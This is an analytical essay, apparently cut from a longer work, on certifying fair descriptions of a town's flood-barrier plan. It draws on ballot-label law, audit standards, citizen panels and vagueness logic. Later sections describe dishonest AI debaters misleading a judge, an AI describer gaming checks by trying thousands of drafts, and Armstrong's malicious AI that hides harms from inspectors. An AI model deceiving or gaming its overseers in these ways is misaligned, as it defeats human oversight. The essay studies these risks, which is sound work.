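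Courts are also reluctant to order that missing facts be added. In 2024, California's Proposition 5 proposed letting voters approve certain local bonds with 55% of the vote instead of two-thirds. The short label on the ballot gave the new threshold but not the old one. A trial judge found room for the old threshold within the 75-word limit and ordered the attorney general to add it. In *Bonta v. Superior Court* (2024), three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed the order. They thought voters would understand the label, noted that the longer summary gave the old threshold, and said the challengers had produced no evidence that anyone would be misled. A leaflet that gave the 1% flood risk with the barrier but not the 5% risk without it would have a similar gap.

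Judges sometimes intervene. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) describes a 2010 case in which an appeals court replaced "reforms" with a form of "change", because "reform" implies improvement. Two years later, a judge replaced "restricts" with "prohibits" in the label for a measure on political donations, at the request of the measure's supporters. In the few days before printing, a court can correct single words fairly easily, but it is much less likely to discover that an important consequence is missing.

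Elmendorf and Spencer also asked 332 students to judge 90 of the state's labels. The students first read a longer description by California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst, then looked for bias in the label without knowing who had written it. They reported some form of bias in 74% of 996 evaluations. The most common complaint, made in 57% of them, was that the label included or left out information selectively. The instructions may have encouraged the students to find fault, and a 75-word label has to leave out most details.

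It was harder to tell whether attorneys general had favoured their own parties. The best estimate was a difference of about 12 percentage points in the direction partisanship would predict, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data could not rule out a difference as large as 46 points. Students also tended to see slightly less bias when they supported the measure, so asking ordinary readers to judge bias does not remove the effect of their own opinions.

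A 2026 California bill would have had the Legislative Analyst write ballot titles instead of the attorney general, but a committee blocked it in May (CalMatters, 2026). The majority party has little reason to support the change while the attorney general is one of its members.

### What an auditor will sign

Auditors have a standard for checking forecasts, International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3400. It comes from the IAASB, an international board that sets auditing standards. Under the version in its 2021 handbook, an auditor examines whether:

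- the assumptions behind a forecast are not unreasonable
- the company has calculated the figures properly from those assumptions
- it has disclosed every material assumption
- it has used the same accounting principles as in its historical accounts.

The auditor does not give an opinion on whether the results will happen, because evidence about future events is too speculative. For the same reason, the auditor normally gives only "moderate" assurance that the assumptions are reasonable. In a sample report in *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023), the auditor uses the cautious wording "nothing has come to our attention" about the assumptions but states positively that the company has prepared the forecast properly from them. The Australian standard from the AUASB similarly permits only limited assurance on assumptions but allows the stronger "reasonable"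 assurance on how the company prepared the figures.

An auditor's report on the flood figures might therefore read:

> We found nothing to suggest that the office's assumptions, including a rise in sea level of no more than 30 centimetres, are unreasonable. The office calculated the 1% figure correctly from those assumptions. We give no opinion on how often the town will flood.

An auditor's review is useful because the auditor can inspect models and records that a resident never sees. The auditor should also check the accuracy of earlier forecasts and refuse the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. But a resident who notices only the signature could easily take it as a guarantee of the 1% figure.

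The standard is more lenient about hypothetical assumptions. A "projection" may rest on events that nobody necessarily expects, as long as they suit the projection's purpose and the company labels them as hypothetical. The planning office could project the town's income on the assumption that all 60 fishing workers find jobs at a new marina. It would have to work out the implications, such as whether the marina had room for 60 employees, but would not have to show that anyone was likely to hire them.

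Auditors are also poorly placed to certify the rest of the leaflet. The standard does not cover forecasts written in general or narrative terms, although it says that many of its procedures may suit them. It limits forecasts to the period for which managers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, which may be much shorter than the life of a barrier. The organisation that wants a favourable report also usually pays for it.

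### Letting opponents look for omissions

The shipping company that uses the harbour has good reason to read the planning office's leaflet closely, but also to exaggerate. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when self-interested people will reveal enough facts for someone else to make an informed decision. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot get away with lying about them.

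A sceptical decision maker can sometimes learn enough from a single informant's silence. Competition between informants helps less sceptical decision makers if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever a decision maker is about to make a different decision from the one they would make if informed, at least one informant must prefer the informed decision and be able to prove the facts that lead to it.

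The resident's values for the barrier's four effects add up to −1. The office wants approval, the company wants rejection, and both know all four facts. If the resident were about to approve after hearing only some of the costs, the company could publish the rest and bring the total down to −1. If the harbour counted for −1 instead of −3, the total would be 1, and the office could overturn a rejection by publishing everything. In both cases the resident reaches the informed verdict without having to suspect anyone.

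The resident may still receive an incomplete description. If a fully informed resident would approve, the company knows it will lose and may not bother to publish the costs. The resident then makes the right decision without learning how close the decision was.

Competition doesn't bring out a fact that neither side gains from raising. Suppose the town could raise the quay instead of building the barrier, and most residents would prefer this if they knew about it. The office has a government grant that it can spend only on the barrier. The company would rather have nothing built, but it would prefer the barrier to a raised quay because only the barrier comes with compensation for lost trade. The two sides may argue about the barrier for months without either mentioning the quay.

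Each side may also not know a fact, or lack the money to establish it. A shipping company can hire an engineer more easily than 200 households can. The town could fund an independent researcher for people who have no well-financed side representing them, and reward anyone who finds a material omission. Paying only for omissions confirmed as material would discourage people from submitting hundreds of trivial ones.

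A printing error in California's 2010 election offers some evidence on competition. Courts had ordered changes to the wording of two measures, but Fresno County printed the old versions. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) compared the county with the rest of the state. The wording affected the result for a measure on state and local tax revenue that attracted little attention, but had no statistically significant effect on the result for a heavily contested measure to overturn the state's global-warming law. With only two measures, other differences between them could explain the contrast, but wording plausibly matters most when voters hear little else about a measure.

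### Debates between AI systems

If people can't check an AI system's description, they might ask a second system to challenge it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Irving and his colleagues hope that honest debaters have an advantage because lies are easier to expose than to defend.

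One reason for the hope is that the judge doesn't have to inspect everything. Suppose the planning office's forecast depends on 1,024 claims. A critic who thinks it is wrong says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. After ten steps, the judge has only one claim to check. Irving and colleagues formalize this idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations could use debate to decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge could check answers only to problems in NP, which is widely believed to be a smaller class.

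The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" is about selective disclosure. A program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six.

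Later experiments used questions about long stories that the judges could not read in full. Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue for two possible answers while quoting from the story, and compared this with a single adviser who argued for one answer, which might be wrong (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and checked their quotations automatically. They compared this with a judge who had no access to the story or a debate (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024).

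| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

Debate has not helped in every design. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that giving people written arguments and counterarguments for competing answers was no better than giving them no arguments. The experiments in which debate did help also used questions with a known correct answer and a text both sides could quote, whereas there is no known correct answer to how prominent the 200 homes should be.

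Another difficulty is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020). The judge then can't distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same length. A forecast of a town's economy in 2150 would give a dishonest debater many opportunities to make such arguments.

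Debate does have an advantage in finding omissions, though. One system proposes a description and claims that it leaves out nothing material, and the other wins by naming a missing fact. The judge then has to consider only that fact. AI debaters whose only goal is to win would have no grants or compensation to protect, so the one arguing against the barrier should readily mention the quay. But two copies of the same model may both overlook the quay. They will also have little reason to raise a fact that the judge doesn't care about, such as the graves beside the access road, even if it matters greatly to a few families.

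### Asking readers before asking them to decide

Economists who use surveys to put a value on environmental changes have a similar problem. They might ask how much a household would pay to protect a marsh, and the answer depends on how they describe the marsh. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon* summarises research on such surveys, which has generally found that answers react to superficial changes in wording but too little to changes of substance.

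*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, by Robert Johnston and colleagues (2017), recommends that a survey clearly explain the present situation, the proposed change and how the change would come about. Researchers should collect evidence that respondents understand this information, accept it and find it credible. They should test the draft in focus groups or individual interviews, then in a small pilot survey. Kenneth Arrow, Robert Solow and colleagues also advised researchers to explore carefully how photographs affect respondents, in a 1993 report for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

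The two faults that the Stirling page describes suggest two tests for the town's leaflet. In the first, the town compares leaflets that differ only in order or wording, which should produce about the same verdicts. In the second, it changes a fact, which should change the verdicts. For example, it could tell two groups in a trial that the plans are hypothetical, then give one group a leaflet about a barrier that removes 200 homes and the other a leaflet about a barrier that removes 20. If both groups approve at the same rate, readers may not have taken in the number, although they might think that flood protection outweighs either loss. The town could find out by asking them how many homes the leaflet mentioned.

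Pretests are good at finding misunderstandings and words that annoy people, but they often miss facts that neither the describer nor the readers know. A hundred residents could understand the leaflet perfectly and call it fair without noticing that it omits the salt marsh.

Citizen panels have more time to examine a proposal. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about twenty voters, chosen partly at random to reflect the state's population, spend several days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure, then write a page for the official voter guide. In 2010, one panel studied Measure 73, which proposed longer mandatory sentences for some crimes. Of its 24 members, 21 opposed the measure, but about 57% of the state's voters approved it.

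*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch et al., 2018) found that reading the panel's statement increased voters' knowledge and made them less likely to support Measure 73. This is good evidence that a panel can draw attention to facts other voters have missed, but not that the statement was balanced. The statement also reported how the panelists had voted, so some readers may have followed their lead instead of weighing the facts.

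Random selection makes a panel hard to pack, but it can easily leave out the people a plan affects most. Suppose the town has 20,000 residents, and 500 of them live in the 200 homes the barrier would remove. The chance that a random panel of 24 includes none of them is about 0.975²⁴, or 54%. The town could reserve two or three seats for these residents. They would have a strong interest in the verdict, but would also know which questions to ask about compensation and rehousing. A reasonable compromise would be to let them question witnesses and propose facts, but leave the final wording to the other members.

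### AI systems as certifiers

An AI certifier could compare a leaflet with the full planning file, claim by claim, and repeat the check whenever the office changed a sentence. It could also answer residents' questions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for the state's 2024 measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot made people better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. But the experiment tested how well an AI system can explain an official description. A system that relies on the planning office's file would have trouble revealing a fact the office left out of it.

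Spotting an omission can be hard even with the original document at hand. *AbsenceBench* (Harvey Fu, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language models a document and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false alarms. Newer models may do far better, since the task is mostly careful comparison. Deciding whether an omission matters also requires judgement.

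*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on that kind of judgement. It asked models to choose the more promising AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Choosing promising research is a different task from finding what a leaflet leaves out, and the experts' labels are opinions. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model that can check every figure in a planning file can also tell which ones should go on the front page.

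An AI system has no house on Quay Street to protect, but its developer or the organisation using it may have a stake in the verdict. If the same model writes the leaflet and certifies it, it will probably overlook the same problems both times. A slanted file could also change its verdict, as slanted rewrites changed the decisions of the small models that Hwang and colleagues tested.

The town could test a certifier by removing known facts from a good leaflet and counting how many it found. To estimate how many omissions remain in a new leaflet, it could use two certifiers and borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. If one certifier finds 12 omissions, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

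**12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20**

Together the certifiers have found 16 omissions, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the certifiers work independently and that every omission is equally easy to find. Two copies of one model might both find the same 12. The formula would then give a total of 12, with none left to find, however many omissions both copies had overlooked. A person who knows the harbour and an AI system that has read the file would make a better pair.

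### Who checks the certifier

A certifier who knows less than the describer can't reliably tell what the description leaves out. The town could appoint a second certifier to check the first, but the second would need to know what both the office and the first certifier had overlooked. Adding more certifiers helps only if they bring new knowledge or a reason to look where the others didn't.

Access to the office's files would help, because a certifier could compare the leaflet with what its authors knew. The town could also punish deliberate omissions. If an omission is worth G to the office, the certifier discovers it with probability q, and the penalty is L, a purely self-interested office will disclose the fact if:

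**q × L > G**

With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than twenty times the gain to deter concealment. Such penalties could work even if residents reject the barrier, because the emails showing that the office knew about the salt marsh would still exist. Penalties can't make the office disclose facts it doesn't know, and they might discourage it from investigating.

The certifier's own opinions are harder to deal with. A certifier has to judge what residents ought to care about to decide which facts are material. If the certifier rules that the harbour's closure is too minor to include, the resident's total changes from −1 to 2 and the barrier passes, even though the certifier hasn't cast a vote or approved a false statement.

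If several certifiers share the job, they need a rule for combining their decisions. Suppose the planning office, the shipping company and a retired judge all review each proposed description. If any one of them can admit a description to the framing set, the company can admit one that leads to rejection and so stop the barrier. If all three have to agree, the office can veto every description that would lead to rejection. A majority rule avoids both outcomes, but it gives the judge the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree.

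### Certifying the procedure

The town could approve a procedure for writing leaflets instead of approving each leaflet. For example, it could require the office to cover a fixed list of subjects, publish its files, give opponents 200 words, test the draft on residents and randomize the order of the main facts. The certifier would then check whether the office had followed these steps.

The main advantage of a procedure is that people can agree on it before they know whom it will help. A town that adopts one years before anyone proposes a barrier has less opportunity to tailor it to the verdict it wants. The Scottish Government, by contrast, remained free to reject the Commission's advice after seeing it.

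A procedure can also build up a record in which people can look for patterns, as Elmendorf and Spencer did with 90 titles. They could not have learned much about an author from one disputed title. A town could similarly check its last 50 leaflets for omissions that came to light later, or for a tendency to put the council's preferred option first. The wide range in Elmendorf and Spencer's results shows that the town would need many cases to detect a modest bias.

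But a careful procedure can still produce a bad description. The Electoral Commission followed an established process in 2015, with interviews, consultation and expert advice, and "leave" remained ambiguous. A describer who knows the procedure can also write to pass it. If the office has to mention every subject on the list, it can use the vaguest words that pass. An AI describer could try thousands of drafts and submit the one that passed every check and was most likely to win approval.

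The town therefore needs a way to reject a leaflet even when the office has followed every step. It could let any resident challenge the text by identifying a false statement, a missing fact or a difference in how the leaflet treats similar facts. A small panel, drawn by lot after the challenge, could decide the case without knowing who had brought it. The panel would have to explain its decision in writing. If it found a missing fact immaterial, the town could publish that fact with the panel's reasons, so that residents who disagreed could still consider it.

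## How strict and loose standards change which futures pass

Rejecting a leaflet can make the barrier easier to approve, but never harder. The unanimity rule lets any admissible description block the plan, so each rejection removes a possible veto.

The proof takes a few lines. As before, A(F) is the framing set of a future F, meaning all its admissible descriptions. Suppose the town tightens its standard, so that it admits only some of the old descriptions and no new ones. Call the smaller set A′(F). If F passed before, readers approved under every description in A(F). Every description in A′(F) also belongs to A(F), so readers approve under all of those too:

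**If A′(F) ⊆ A(F) and F passes with A(F), then F passes with A′(F).**

A future that fails under the looser standard can pass under the tighter one. This happens to F if the only leaflet that leads to rejection is one that the tighter standard excludes. A stricter standard for descriptions therefore makes it easier for a plan to pass.

Bernheim and Rangel point out the same relation in their own criterion. It can rank more pairs of options when an analyst discards some of a person's choices, and fewer when the analyst adds more. They also warn that choices from every conceivable situation might conflict so often that the choices would give almost no guidance. A town that admitted every conceivable leaflet would have the same problem, since almost any plan would fail to win approval under some leaflet.

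A standard can also be so strict that no description meets it. Suppose it required a leaflet to mention every consequence of the barrier and fit on one page. No leaflet could do both, so every plan would pass by default unless the rule also required at least one admissible description. With that requirement, a stricter standard can make a plan fail only by excluding every description.

If the town permits only one description, its author has a great deal of power over the verdict, because they can try many acceptable drafts and submit the one most likely to get the verdict they want. Nobody will see a conflict between descriptions, since there is only one and, as Bernheim and Rangel remark, every choice is coherent taken by itself.

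### Reasons for excluding a description

The planning office gains whenever the certifier excludes an unfavourable leaflet, so it has a motive to find fault with such leaflets. The town needs grounds for exclusion that don't depend on the verdict.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice if the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone picks x after hearing the options described aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If an analyst learned that the room was dark, they would trust the choice of x, because writing is hard to read in the dark. That is a reason to distrust the choice of y whichever option the analyst prefers.

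The town could copy this with a short quiz. If most people who watched the film about the barrier thought the barrier would remove 20 homes instead of 200, the town could exclude the film, whether or not its viewers had approved. The town would have to quiz viewers of every description and set the same pass mark for each, or the office could demand a quiz only for the ones it disliked.

A certifier could also ask residents which leaflet they trust most. Bernheim and Rangel are sceptical of this kind of "meta-choice", a choice between choices. It is one more choice made in one more situation, so adding it can't make their criterion more decisive. It helps only if the analyst also discards the choice that lost, which means treating the meta-choice as more authoritative than the original. The only justification for that would be a further meta-choice, and so on without end. Residents' preferences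 may still be useful to a certifier, but they don't settle which leaflet is right.

### Two barriers under three standards

Suppose the engineers produce a second design for the barrier that gives the same protection but lets medium-sized ships through, which saves some of the fishing jobs. One resident values the effects as follows.

| Effect | Original barrier | Revised barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Flood protection | 10 | 10 |
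| Lost homes | −4 | −4 |
| Lost jobs | −4 | −3 |
| Restricted harbour | −3 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | 1 |

This resident should reject the original and approve the revised version. The example assumes for now that the resident adds up whatever the leaflet mentions, and that wording and emphasis have no effect. The next table gives the lowest total any admissible leaflet produces, because that leaflet decides the outcome under the unanimity rule.

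| Standard | Original barrier | Revised barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −11, fails | −9, fails |
| Accuracy and completeness | −1, fails | 1, passes |
| Accuracy and brevity | 2, passes | 6, passes |

If accuracy is the only standard, a leaflet that lists only the costs is admissible, and both designs fail. Completeness excludes that leaflet and gives the right answer for both designs. The brevity standard requires the office to drop every effect worth 3 or less and keep the rest. This removes the harbour from the account of the original barrier, so that design wrongly passes.

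Completeness and brevity are both stricter than accuracy alone, so both let more plans through. But neither one's set of allowed framings contains the other's, and the proof above doesn't cover how they compare. What each standard excludes matters more here than how much it excludes, because completeness rules out the misleading leaflet and brevity rules out the full account.

Changing "must" to "may" fixes the brevity standard in this example. If the office may drop effects worth 3 or less but doesn't have to, the full account of the original barrier stays in the framing set and blocks it. The revised barrier still passes, because its total is positive whichever small costs the office omits. But optional omission can also block a good plan. If the revised barrier's benefit of 10 were 8 for flood protection and 2 for a new seafront path, the office could leave the path out of a leaflet and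 bring the total down to −1.

Any cut-off of this kind also encourages people to split effects up. An office that listed the homes on Quay Street and Chapel Row separately, at −2 each, could leave both out. The standard would need a rule for which losses to count as one.

### How much emphasis a plan can survive

Complete leaflets can still differ in emphasis. As a simple model, suppose that a describer can make the benefits seem larger or smaller by a share e, and can do the same to the costs. If the true benefits are B and the true costs are C, the least favourable admissible leaflet shrinks the benefits to (1 − e)B and swells the costs to (1 + e)C. The plan passes under every leaflet only if the resident approves even then:

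**(1 − e)B > (1 + e)C, or B/C > (1 + e)/(1 − e)**

| Emphasis allowed (e) | Benefits needed for each unit of cost | Revised barrier (10 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1 | Passes |
| 0.05 | more than 1.11 | Passes narrowly |
| 0.1 | more than 1.22 | Fails |
| 0.2 | more than 1.5 | Fails |
| 0.5 | more than 3 | Fails |

The revised barrier still passes with emphasis of up to about 5.3%, or one part in nineteen. The neighbour whose own house floods values the protection at 20 and the original barrier's total costs at 5, and would approve even if leaflets could exaggerate by half.

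A loose rule on emphasis thus works like requiring a larger margin of benefit over cost. Unusually, nobody has to identify the neutral leaflet to apply it. In the town's trial, approval was 58% or 49%, depending on the order of the leaflet. The barrier fails under the unanimity rule because 49% is not a majority, so the town doesn't need to know which figure is fair.

If the town instead allows one leaflet and lets the office write it, e measures the office's power. At e = 0.2, the office can win approval for any plan with benefits above two-thirds of its costs, while an opponent who wrote the leaflet could defeat any plan with benefits below one and a half times its costs. Both barriers fall between those limits, so whoever writes the leaflet can decide whether they are approved. On this model, the nine-point gap in the trial is the share of residents whose votes similarly depend on the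 order of the leaflet.

The model is crude, because real emphasis doesn't scale all costs equally. A photograph of Chapel Row might double the weight readers give to the homes without changing the weight they give to the harbour. Readers also differ in how easily emphasis sways them. Still, a certifier who allows a lot of slant should expect the unanimity rule to reject many plans that are only moderately good.

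### When readers make random mistakes

Some rejections have nothing to do with the description. A reader may be tired, misread a number or press the wrong button. Suppose each description of a good plan has a 95% chance of leading to approval, and the errors are independent. The chance that all n descriptions lead to approval is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Descriptions tested | Chance that all lead to approval |
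|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

With twenty descriptions, the plan fails nearly two times in three, even though no description gives anyone a reason to reject it. To give the plan a 95% chance of passing all twenty, the town would need tests that each wrongly reject it only about once in 390 times.

If the errors share a cause, they tend to occur together, and the chance of passing is closer to 95%. A storm during the week of the trial, for example, might affect every group of readers in the same way. Errors are more likely to be independent when each description goes to a different random group. Suppose 55% of the town would approve whichever leaflet they read, and the town tests twenty leaflets. With 100 people in each group, a majority approves in all twenty groups only about 2% of the time, compared with about 76% of the time with 500 people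 in each.

Testing again is cheaper than recruiting very large groups. If the town repeats every test that ends in rejection with new readers, and counts the rejection only if they also reject the description, the error rate per description falls from 5% to 0.25%. The good plan then passes all twenty tests 95% of the time. A leaflet that puts people off should usually do so both times, so retesting removes few correct rejections.

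### Requiring most descriptions instead of all

The town could instead require approval under a fixed share of the descriptions. If 18 out of 20 were enough, the plan with a 95% chance in each test would pass 92% of the time without any retesting.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar rule, the preponderance criterion. If a person usually chooses x over y and only rarely y over x, the analyst follows the usual choice and ignores the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this rule.

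The first problem also affects Armstrong's averages, because anyone can produce more situations by varying a detail. If 17 of 20 leaflets lead to approval, one short of the required 90%, the office can add ten cheerful leaflets that all lead to approval and reach 27 of 30. Weighting each kind of description by how often people meet it in real life would prevent this, but it would favour whatever is familiar.

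The other problem is that people may choose best in a rare situation. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who usually misunderstands the options unless they are presented in one particular way. If residents grasp the flood risk only when they see the thirty-year figures, and one leaflet in twenty includes them, the rule could favor the choices of readers who misunderstood the decision over those of the few who understood it.

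A mixed rule reduces the first problem. The town could fix five kinds of description in advance, such as text, photographs and film, and test four versions of each. A plan would pass if at least three of the four versions of every kind led to approval. The good plan would pass about 93% of the time, and the office would gain nothing from writing more cheerful text. But three muddled versions could still outweigh an unusually clear one of the same kind, so the town would have to notice that it was clearer and treat it as a separate kind.

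### Balance in each leaflet or across the set

The town might allow slanted leaflets if each one that favours the barrier is paired with another that opposes it by the same amount.

Balancing each leaflet with an opposite one offers no protection under the unanimity rule, because the plan must pass under both. If one leaflet exaggerates the benefits by half and the other exaggerates the costs by half, the plan needs benefits of more than three times its costs to pass under the one that exaggerates the costs. If each leaflet had to stay within 10%, benefits of 1.22 times the costs would be enough. Allowing one-sided leaflets in pairs is even worse, because it guarantees that one leaflet will describe only the costs.

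Matching pairs make more sense when the town adds up the votes of people who read different leaflets. If half the residents get each one, the slants partly cancel. They cancel exactly only if each leaflet sways the same number of people, and that number depends on how many were undecided before reading it.

They also make sense when everyone reads both leaflets. The pair is then a single long description, and the certifier should judge its balance as a whole. Each leaflet can be as one-sided as its writers like, because neither is approved without the other. The town would have to check that people read both, since a resident who stops after the first has read only a one-sided leaflet, even if the certifier approved the pair.

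### Approval that is neither true nor false

The unanimity rule fails both a plan that everybody rejects and a plan that people approve under nineteen descriptions out of twenty. Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, offers a way to tell them apart. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, argued that a vague sentence is true if it is true on all admissible ways of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If Herbert has a middling amount of hair, some admissible definitions of "bald" include him and others don't, so "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false.

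The sentence "The resident approves of the barrier" can be treated in the same way, with admissible descriptions replacing the ways of making the sentence precise. It is true if the resident approves of the barrier under every admissible description and false if the resident rejects it under every one. Otherwise the sentence is neither true nor false, and the resident's attitude is unsettled. Fine's definition requires at least one way of making the language precise, just as the unanimity rule requires at least one description.

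The theory is useful because it lets a compound statement be true or false even when its parts are unsettled. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the boundary puts the blob on both sides. Fine calls such links between unsettled statements penumbral connections.

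If leaflets can exaggerate by 10%, approval of either barrier design depends on the leaflet. But the revised barrier has the same benefit as the original and lower costs, so it comes out ahead under every description, as long as the two leaflets match. A town that recorded only that both designs failed would lose this comparison, which the engineers need.

Fine also requires a sentence that is already true or false to stay so as the language becomes more precise. Likewise, unanimous approval and unanimous rejection remain when the town excludes more descriptions. A gap can become either one, depending on which descriptions the town excludes.

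The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes subvaluationism, the mirror image of this theory, which counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise. An office that may pick any admissible leaflet is using the same standard, since it needs only one leaflet that gets the resident's approval. By that standard, the resident would both approve of the original barrier and reject it, and the office would report the approval.

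The comparison is imperfect, because a slanted leaflet may well mislead people about the barrier, while a definition of "bald" that draws the line at 5,000 hairs doesn't mislead anyone about Herbert. Fine has since proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns a range of cases rather than a single one. But the logic of "true under all of them" holds whether or not it is the right theory of words like "bald".

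### When "admissible" is vague too

A harder problem is that "admissible" also has borderline cases. Fine treats the word as a basic notion and accepts that the set of admissible ways may be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with twilight, the borderline between day and night, which itself has no clear beginning. Similarly, reasonable people could disagree about whether to admit a balanced film with mournful music.

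Suppose the town has three reasonable standards and can't choose between them. It might play safe and require the plan to pass under each. But the plan then has to win approval under every description that any of the three standards admits:

**F passes under A₁, A₂ and A₃ if and only if F passes under A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃.**

The town can't avoid choosing a standard by requiring, out of caution, that all three agree, because that amounts to using a looser standard than any of them. If any one of the three admits the mournful film, and that film frightens people out of approving anything, no plan will pass.

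Fine mentions the possibility of treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. The town could list doubtful descriptions separately and report that the barrier passed under all eighteen clearly admissible descriptions and failed under one of the two doubtful ones. Residents would learn more from that than from a bare "fail". But the edge of the doubtful list would also be vague, and Fine sees no natural point at which the series of borderline cases stops. Somebody eventually has to draw a partly arbitrary line, as people do when they set a voting age.

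### Whether the status quo must pass too

The unanimity rule favours not building the barrier whenever residents' approval depends on how the future is described. But residents might not approve of a future without the barrier under every description either.

Suppose the town requires both futures to pass the same test. Leaving things alone keeps homes, jobs and harbour access worth 9 to the resident, and gives up flood protection worth 10. With 10% emphasis, the totals are as follows.

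| Future | Least favourable leaflet | Most favourable leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Build the revised barrier | −0.9 | 2.9 |
| Leave things alone | −2.9 | 0.9 |

Neither future passes, but one of them is going to happen. A natural tie-breaker is to choose the future whose least favourable leaflet scores higher, which here is the barrier. In general, the two lowest scores are:

**Build: (B − C) − e(B + C)**

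**Leave alone: (C − B) − e(B + C)**

The emphasis term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the town builds whenever B is greater than C. This treats both futures fairly but removes the extra caution. In this model, the unanimity rule is more cautious than a plain comparison of benefits and costs only because it favours the status quo.

Whether that bias is desirable depends on how much harm waiting could do. If the town spends two years redesigning the barrier, it faces nearly a 10% chance of a severe flood in that time. A town that exempts the status quo from the test should at least describe the status quo in as much detail as the plan.

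The label can also affect the verdict. Bernheim and Rangel note that calling an option the "status quo" may change what people choose, even though the label isn't part of the option. The leaflets could refer to "Plan A" and "Plan B" instead, but everyone in the town would know which was which.

Offering more plans reduces the bias too. If the town considers five good plans and each has an independent 36% chance of surviving twenty descriptions, at least one passes 89% of the time. But offering more plans also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If each bad plan has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is about 5% among five bad plans and almost 100% among a thousand.

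### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

An AI system could search through far more than a thousand plans. Armstrong (2014) argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that choosing a future this way is dangerous, whatever test the futures have to pass.

The argument begins with a malicious AI system that people have restricted to designing future worlds and presenting them for inspection, along with a way of bringing each one about. It carries out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It would look for a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive but hides terrible features. The inspectors' values, methods of investigation and clever follow-up questions are together much simpler than a universe, so the system has plenty of room to satisfy the inspectors and put the suffering somewhere they won't look.

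The malicious system only illustrates the possibility. If siren worlds can exist, an exhaustive search by an innocent program would find them too. It would also find what Armstrong calls "marketing worlds", which score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. Nobody has deliberately hidden anything evil in these worlds, but they may be terrible in other respects. In a good world, people don't announce that they are happy in case somebody is watching. Armstrong imagines two superintelligent systems competing for an inspector's approval. One has a population of independent, happy people, while the other can always arrange a better score because its population consists of puppets that it can make do or seem to feel anything.

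The unanimity rule is an inspection of this kind, and a search will exploit whatever its standard leaves out. Under the brevity standard, for example, the search could find a plan with a benefit of 10 and six costs of exactly 3. The total is −8, but the only admissible leaflet mentions no costs. Completeness would close that gap, but the search might then find plans with harms that nobody knows how to describe, or plans for which the forecasting model happens to be too optimistic. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem in principle, because the search then selects plans that pass those as well.

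The risk of choosing a bad plan depends heavily on how the town selects from the plans that pass. Suppose a system searches a million plans, of which a thousand are good. Each good plan has a 36% chance of surviving twenty descriptions, so about 360 pass. One bad plan, a marketing plan, also passes every description and gets the highest score, while the inspection catches all the other bad plans. The town has about a 1 in 361 chance of getting the marketing plan if it picks at random from the plans that pass, but is certain to get it if it picks the plan with the highest score.

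Adding descriptions can make the marketing plan more likely to be picked. With a hundred descriptions instead of twenty, random errors rule out all but about six of the good plans, so a random pick from the remaining plans gets the marketing plan about one time in seven. More descriptions help only if some of them show what is wrong with the marketing plan.

### Searching less thoroughly

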